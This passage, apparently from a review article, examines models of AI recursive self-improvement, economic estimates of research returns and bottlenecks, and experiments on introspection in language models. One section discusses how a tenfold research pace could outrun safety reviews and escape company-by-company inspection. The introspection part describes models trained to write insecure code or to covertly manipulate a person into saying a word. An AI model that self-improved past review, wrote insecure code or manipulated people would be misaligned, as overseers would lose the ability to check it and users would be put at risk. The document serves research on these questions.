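The threshold at *r* = 1 is therefore where λ equals β. Outside the loop, when research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually doubles *r* times for every doubling of effort, so economists can try to estimate this ratio from past data.

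In the worked example, λ is 1 because systems that run twice as fast do twice as much research. The research needed for each doubling rises by a factor of 2^β, so a factor of 1.5 means β is about 0.58 and *r* is about 1.7.

| Research needed for each doubling | *r* | Successive doublings, in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | No upper limit (β = 0) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite after 4 years |
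| 1.5 times the last | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | Infinite after 8 years |
| 2 times the last | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times the last | 0.6 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | Progress slows |
| Same as the last, with a three-month minimum | No upper limit (β = 0) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 … | 16-fold a year, never infinite |

The value of λ matters as much as that of β. In the row where each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, if automated researchers get in each other's way so that λ is 0.7, *r* falls to 1.2 and the limit moves from 8 years to about 26. If λ is 0.5, *r* is below 1 and progress slows down, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before. A modest error in measuring either exponent can therefore change whether progress is predicted to speed up or slow down.

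Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β. This passes 1 at the same point as the ratio, when λ exceeds β, but their other values differ and can't be compared. Ord cautions that, because *A* measures efficiency, the model describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion". Real systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

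### Why infinite growth needs vanishing delays

The equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord's main objection is that a feedback loop improves things in steps, and each step takes time. He compares it to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but with AI each step lasts one generation time, which may be months or years.

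If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot become infinite by any date, however large the steps are, because only a finite number of generations can occur before then. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. In the continuous version of the equation, the level becomes infinite after one generation time. In the stepwise version, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which is very fast growth but still finite at every step.

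Ord proves that a stepwise loop reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any finite amount. Very large improvements cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the generations take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … years grows without limit. Such a loop never reaches infinity, even if each generation multiplies the system's level by an enormous and growing factor. But if the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01 rather than 1/*n*, their total is finite, and even an improvement of 1/*n* in the *n*th generation is enough to reach infinity in finite time.

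Yudkowsky's scenario meets both conditions because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Each generation in that scenario is also one doubling, but the two can differ. If a company produced a new system every three months, and each system was a bigger multiple of the last, the doubling time would shrink towards zero while the generation time stayed at three months. Growth would go past 16-fold a year and keep accelerating, but it would not become infinite.

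Growth of this sort belongs to a class between exponential and singular. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet it has a finite value at every date. An example is double exponential growth, in which the number of doublings completed itself grows exponentially. In the equation with *r*, this class does not exist, because any value above 1 leads to a singularity. More general equations do allow it. If the rate of change of *A* is some function *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level *A*₀ is:

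*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

The integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. The total is finite for *f*(*A*) = *A*² but infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, which gives doubly exponential growth. Ord suggests that such growth could happen if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose, by learning from the others' work. In continuous models he finds only a narrow zone of such cases. Once he includes the generation time, they become the normal result whenever the gains grow more than proportionally but the generation time cannot fall to zero.

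Ord thinks it very unlikely that the delay could get close to zero. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. If each generation improves the system by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, and settle into a much faster exponential when the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth would eventually level off as the system approached a ceiling, such as the best that its type of hardware, algorithm or training data allows. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

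*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles. The model counts only the part of each gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system, so slow human review weakens the loop even if the AI is very capable. More computing power or staff speeds up progress but does not necessarily change the ratio. At very high research speeds, the length of the cycle limits growth. With a ratio of 1.5, a gain could grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, however much computing power the company had. Burtsev also finds that the loop can amplify itself for a while and then stop, because research difficulty catches up.

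### Do smarter systems design proportionally better ones?

Chalmers wanted to state Good's argument precisely enough to criticise it. In his version, a series of AI systems, each designing a better one, leads to a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He calls the crucial assumption a "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each 10% gain leads to another 10% gain, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

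The thesis concerns generations rather than years. With a new generation every six months, 49 generations would take more than 24 years. To argue that the process would be quick, Chalmers has to add that the systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. When he combines a 10% gain in intelligence with a doubling of speed in each generation, he gets infinitely many generations in four years. This is the same sum as Yudkowsky's, and it also assumes that each generation takes the same amount of work.

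Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results, and gives the example of Alan Turing and an average human, whose somewhat different abilities led to "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". He also argues that the thesis only needs to hold for enough steps to pass well beyond human level, and that even limited gains in intelligence would have some of the same effects if speed rose a great deal.

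Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is far too little evidence for so large a claim. Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so his example can't show that high returns would last through a long series of improvements. The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is not obvious that his own first designs could design anything.

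Thorstad does not try to prove that an explosion is impossible. He gives five reasons for demanding much stronger evidence:

- Sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that this is a feature of the problems, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it.
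- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be hurried, the job gets only ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that a chip can withstand and the size of atoms.
- Large increases in computing power have bought much smaller increases in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has gone with roughly linear gains.

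He uses world population, which grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, to show the danger of extending a curve. A well-known model from 1960 extended that growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These objections are strong against anyone who treats the explosion as the default, but some are stronger than others. Diminishing returns alone cannot rule out an explosion, since the worked example still produces runaway growth when each improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of further improvements grows as fast as research capacity. The drug figures don't show whether this is true for AI, because a new medicine does not add to the number of researchers.

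The objection about performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. As Ord notes, the same record of computer chess is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Choosing odds is not enough to defend Chalmers's argument, which he concedes would fail if one measured intelligence on a logarithmic scale. He needs a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and on which gains also stay proportional. For a self-improvement loop, the useful measure would be how much a better system speeds up AI research, which neither chess ratings nor odds show.

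Thorstad's complaint that Turing is only one point on the curve also applies, to some extent, to sceptics. Ord shows that we cannot tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will become infinite, because slow growth can later speed up and fast growth can later slow down. Evidence of diminishing returns today counts against an explosion but does not rule it out.

Much of the disagreement is about how far intelligence would have to grow. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement would produce a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this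 more modest claim.

### How a finite speed-up affects oversight

Even with the bottleneck that Thorstad describes, research could go ten times faster. Ord uses the same figure to explain why a self-improvement loop could be dangerous without ever becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

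If a company's research moved at ten times the human pace, a three-month safety review would span two and a half years of progress at the human pace, and the system under review might no longer be in use when the review ended. If software efficiency grew 16-fold a year, it would double during the same review. The company could pause until the review finished, but it would then give up most of the speed, and a competitor might not wait. The tenfold pace would also widen the gap between competitors, because a rival six months behind would be behind by five years of progress at today's pace. Ord also expects larger jumps between releases, which would give society fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately capable systems before much more capable ones arrive.

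It would also be hard to know in time which kind of growth was under way. In every row of the table the first doubling takes two years, so a runaway and a slowdown look the same until then. The second doubling takes between one and three years. Precise measurements of AI capability could then help tell them apart, but existing measures are rough. Even visible acceleration would not show which kind of growth it was. Ord calculates that if some measure of intelligence rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but the measure would never become infinite. In Burtsev's model, a loop can start to amplify itself before any acceleration shows, while a large budget can produce rapid progress without self-amplification. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole industry self-amplifying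 when no single company is, so an inspector who looked at one company at a time would miss it.

Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training stage that rewards a model for answers a program can check. Generation time is probably easier to observe than *r*, since a company knows when it started work on a model and when that model began to help with the next one. It also determines how long people have to examine one system before its successor is ready.

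## What past research data say about bottlenecks

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can yet observe the returns to doing so. Economists instead estimate *r* from past data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) starts from the identity that a field's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, their average productivity must be falling. Bloom and colleagues examined data on computer chips, farming and medicine, along with the accounts of individual companies, and found falling research productivity everywhere they looked.

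Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the density of computer chips doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), based on an early draft, reported that research productivity was falling by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage from the draft quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*.

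But research productivity can fall whether *r* is above or below 1. Over about forty years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so *r* for chips was close to 5. In the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so *r* is only about 0.4. These are rough estimates. Bloom and colleagues also measure effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower if only the number of researchers grows. Even so, the two values are so far apart that we can't use evidence from other fields to determine *r* for AI.

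### Estimates of *r* for AI software

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. It measures output by software efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, and research effort by the number of papers published in each field. If the number of papers a year doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, *r* is 1.5.

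The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, so its low end is just above 1. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both extend below 1.

The number of papers is a crude measure of research. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers omits that work. The output data is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

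They also tried measuring research input directly, using OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts *r* just below 1. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which probably grew more slowly, so including it would probably raise *r*.

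Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the tools around a model, so the true value could also be higher. The estimates also measure how much computing power developers need to train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how much is needed to run one.

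### From *r* to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues take the three central estimates as a starting point and work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take:

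4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues state that this holds only if *r* stays at these levels and no other bottleneck emerges. The timing also depends on the size of the two exponents. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

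### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so it matters whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma).

If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and the condition for a runaway is the usual one, *r* above 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many automated researchers a company runs. A runaway would still be possible if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved, but in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

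One estimate of σ comes from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. When two inputs are good substitutes, companies buy a lot more of the one that gets cheaper, and these companies did. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power, they used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This makes σ about 2.6, so on this estimate a shortage of chips would not prevent a runaway.

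But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which grew enormously. If a company's computing power and the largest models both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as if extra staff could not replace the experiments. This version of the model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

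Both versions have problems. The version based on raw computing power uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, which fell from 2.6 to about zero. In one of the paper's robustness checks, calculating the price of computing power differently also lowered the 2.6 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

The version based on large experiments depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

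Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case in which σ is exactly 1. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only about 26%. Every estimate of *r* then falls to a third of its value, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. This correction is well within the range of the evidence, and it changes the prediction from a runaway to a slowdown.

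The ceiling on research speed could be high even if σ is below 1. In the standard formula, with equal weights on labour and computing power, an unlimited supply of researchers multiplies the pace by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is about 32 when σ is 0.83, close to the 30 given in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. It falls to 4 when σ is 0.67 and to 2 when σ is 0.5. A thirtyfold pace would fit two and a half years of progress into a month, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion even though it never becomes a runaway.

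Researchers could also get round a shortage of chips by learning more from small experiments. If they could extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, the computing power for one full-size experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu show that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the conditions for a runaway, so the extrapolation would have to keep getting better. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small runs already works. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most computing power to find and validate.

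### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

Developers increasingly rely on synthetic data produced by models themselves. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the results. Chen and colleagues find that this works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but less well where it can't. In the research they survey, the strongest self-improvement comes with the most reliable checks. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest.

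This method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore limit AI in other fields more than it limits the self-improvement loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this possibility by separating narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at most other economically valuable work.

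A program can check whether a change makes training faster, but it can't choose which problems are worth working on. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate bottleneck, which better checking would not remove.

### Tasks that resist automation

Computer engineers have a name, Amdahl's law, for Thorstad's point that one slow step can hold back a whole process. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

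speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI can accelerate and *S* is how many times faster it does that share. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about five times as fast as before. If it works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the ten days of human work would remain, which is why the speedup is limited to tenfold.

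Once AI is very fast, giving it more of the tasks helps far more than making it faster. In the same example, going from a hundred times human speed to infinite speed saves less than a day. If AI at a hundred times human speed also took over nine of the remaining ten days of work, the project would take about two days, a fifty-fold speed-up.

Amdahl's law also assumes that other work can never make up for a slow task. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive AI is at them.

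The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the human share of the work will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this, with each 1% improvement in technology reducing the share of tasks only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that share halved with every doubling of technology, the maximum speedup in the project example would rise from tenfold to twentyfold, then fortyfold. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

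Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a wider loop in which advances in one research field help others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough.

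The question at issue is whether automation will advance that fast, and Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks are likely to remain hard to automate or how strongly they would constrain progress. The simulation also relies on new hardware, which takes years to manufacture, and on investment on the scale of a whole economy, which would be much harder to hide than a software project inside one company. So the result supports an explosion over several years more than a sudden, secret one. "Singularity" also has its mathematical meaning here, and Ord's argument about minimum generation times applies to it.

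### Long training runs and parallel work

A training run for a leading model can last three months or more. Companies can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The equation behind *r* leaves out such delays, because it allows any amount of progress in any period if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify an improvement, install it, test it and probably repeat the process several times.

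Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes two limits on working in parallel. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments side by side but do not make each one shorter. Second, AI researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of the same model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

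Automated researchers would have advantages too. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment records. Trammell thinks switching from human to automated research could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. After that, further increases would depend on better tools for dividing and combining the work, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

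If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard prediction from *r* still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Past data is a poor guide to which of these will happen. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, so history contains little evidence about the opposite situation. In his model, an *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion without new inputs, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

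### The case for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is now from the available data. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has risen recently. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

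Such figures would improve the estimates, but staff, computing power and data would still all be growing at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that separate them:

- Researchers could control which algorithms and which training data they use, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, a software intelligence explosion would be less likely.
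- They could give different researchers computing budgets at random and compare the innovations that result. This would test directly how far labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu had to infer from company spending.
- They could check whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work well in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.

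Trammell suggests studying the limits on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One such problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

There is still little evidence on these questions. Whitfill and Wu announced in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ, but a year later Chan and colleagues still relied on the original 27 observations and called for more data. In July 2026 Trammell wrote that the limits on parallel research had "barely been studied". The finding that transformers bring much larger gains in big training runs partly answers the question about scale and suggests that small experiments can miss important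 advances.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The commenter preferred to study what prevents AI from doing the tasks involved, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. Ho and Whitfill caution that experiments could still leave researchers with a flawed model. Cost is another obstacle, because very few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test whether an idea works at the largest scale.

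## Experiments on self-awareness in language models

Economists still lack the experiments that would show how fast AI can improve itself. Researchers have run many more experiments on self-awareness, the other part of the popular claim, because they can question a model, alter it, and question it again.

The main difficulty is that a model may only be repeating how people write about their thoughts, feelings and motives. To rule this out, researchers try to give the model something to report that it could not have learned from text. They also check that it doesn't report this when it is absent.

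### Knowledge of trained habits

Jan Betley and colleagues took this approach in 2025. They trained models to have a habit, such as preferring a gamble to a smaller but certain reward, using examples that never described the habit. When they then asked the models about their attitude to such choices, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the tests on openly available models. They trained one to gamble, another to write code with security holes, and a third to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without using the word itself. Then they asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Even when they retrained only a tiny part of one layer of the network, the models described their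 habits correctly in 100% of answers about gambling and 85% of answers about code. For answers about the game, the figures were 66% when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

The models could not have copied these answers from human text, because no text describes what researchers have just done to a particular model. But the answers do not show that the models examined themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same results without retraining, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. A general push towards risk might make a model more likely both to choose gambles and to call itself "risky". The knowledge was also narrow, since the pattern that made a model call itself risk-seeking led it to call its code insecure only about 20% of the time.

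Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model to predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to do this and found that each predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. This suggests that the models used information the data did not contain. But a model can predict how it would answer a question by working out the answer. Later research also found that models predict one another better the more alike they are, which could explain why a model predicts itself best.

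### Planted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He then told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

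Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before using the word. The last condition excludes cases in which Claude worked out the answer from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To check whether the injections simply made Claude say yes more often, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and found no such effect.

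The ability depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if Claude had said it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in Claude's activations before the inserted word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But Claude made up its reason for having thought of bread.

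Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and edit. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested large Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma and also removed the part of its activity that makes it refuse requests, because models may learn in training to deny having thoughts.

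| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different injection strengths and counted answers differently. But the effect extends beyond Claude, and noticing an injection is much easier than identifying the injected concept. When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

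Some of the detections probably come only from a tendency to say yes. At one setting where Qwen reported many of the injections, the injections also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect.

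Repeating human text does not explain the ability to detect injected thoughts either. Macar and colleagues tested a version of Gemma with only pre-training, which teaches a model to continue text. It reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. They then tested another open model, OLMo, at successive stages of training. After learning to imitate example answers, OLMo still could not tell whether a thought had been injected. It gained that ability only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

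In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through traces left in its record of the earlier conversation. When they asked whether they had injected a concept, the probability that the model answered yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they first gave it a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Signs of detection were strong in the later layers but faded in the last few, so a model may hold information about itself that its answers do not reveal.

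These results are hard to interpret as one stable ability. The same document reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injections also shifted the Qwen model's answers by up to 26 percentage points on some unrelated but confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

### What the models notice

Lindsey's main experiment has only two kinds of trial, so a model gets the same score whether it notices a change to its activations or only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind, in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original version, often reported these trials as injected thoughts. When the models could also choose "manipulation through text", Llama did little better than chance, and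 Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues accept that the reports in Lindsey's experiment depend on the model's internal state, but they doubt that the model represents that state *as its own*. A simple program could pass the test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it exceeded a threshold, without doing anything we would normally call introspection.

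Their experiment doesn't settle the question for Claude, because outsiders cannot edit its activations. An instruction to be obsessed with a concept also changes a model's internal state, so a model that monitors itself might confuse the effect of the instruction with that of an edit to its activations. In a separate test, Lindsey found that Claude could report a planted word while correctly copying the unrelated sentence it was reading, so it can distinguish planted concepts from text to some extent. He acknowledges that none of his experiments directly shows that Claude represents its own states.

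None of these experiments tested Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, because none measured whether a model that knows more about itself does better AI research or improves faster. They suggest, however, that introspection and general ability can vary separately. Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points, on concepts not used in training, by adding a single trained list of numbers to the network. Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at introspection, but found no strong correlation between capability and success at introspection among the other Claude models. Researchers could test the conjecture more directly by comparing Gemma's results on the same machine-learning tasks with and without the added numbers.

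### A shared workspace

The experiment most closely related to the science of consciousness is based on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialist systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared "workspace" that the other systems can read.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes Claude more likely to produce that word later, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. They could then list the words that Claude's activity at a given moment made more likely, even if Claude never produced them.

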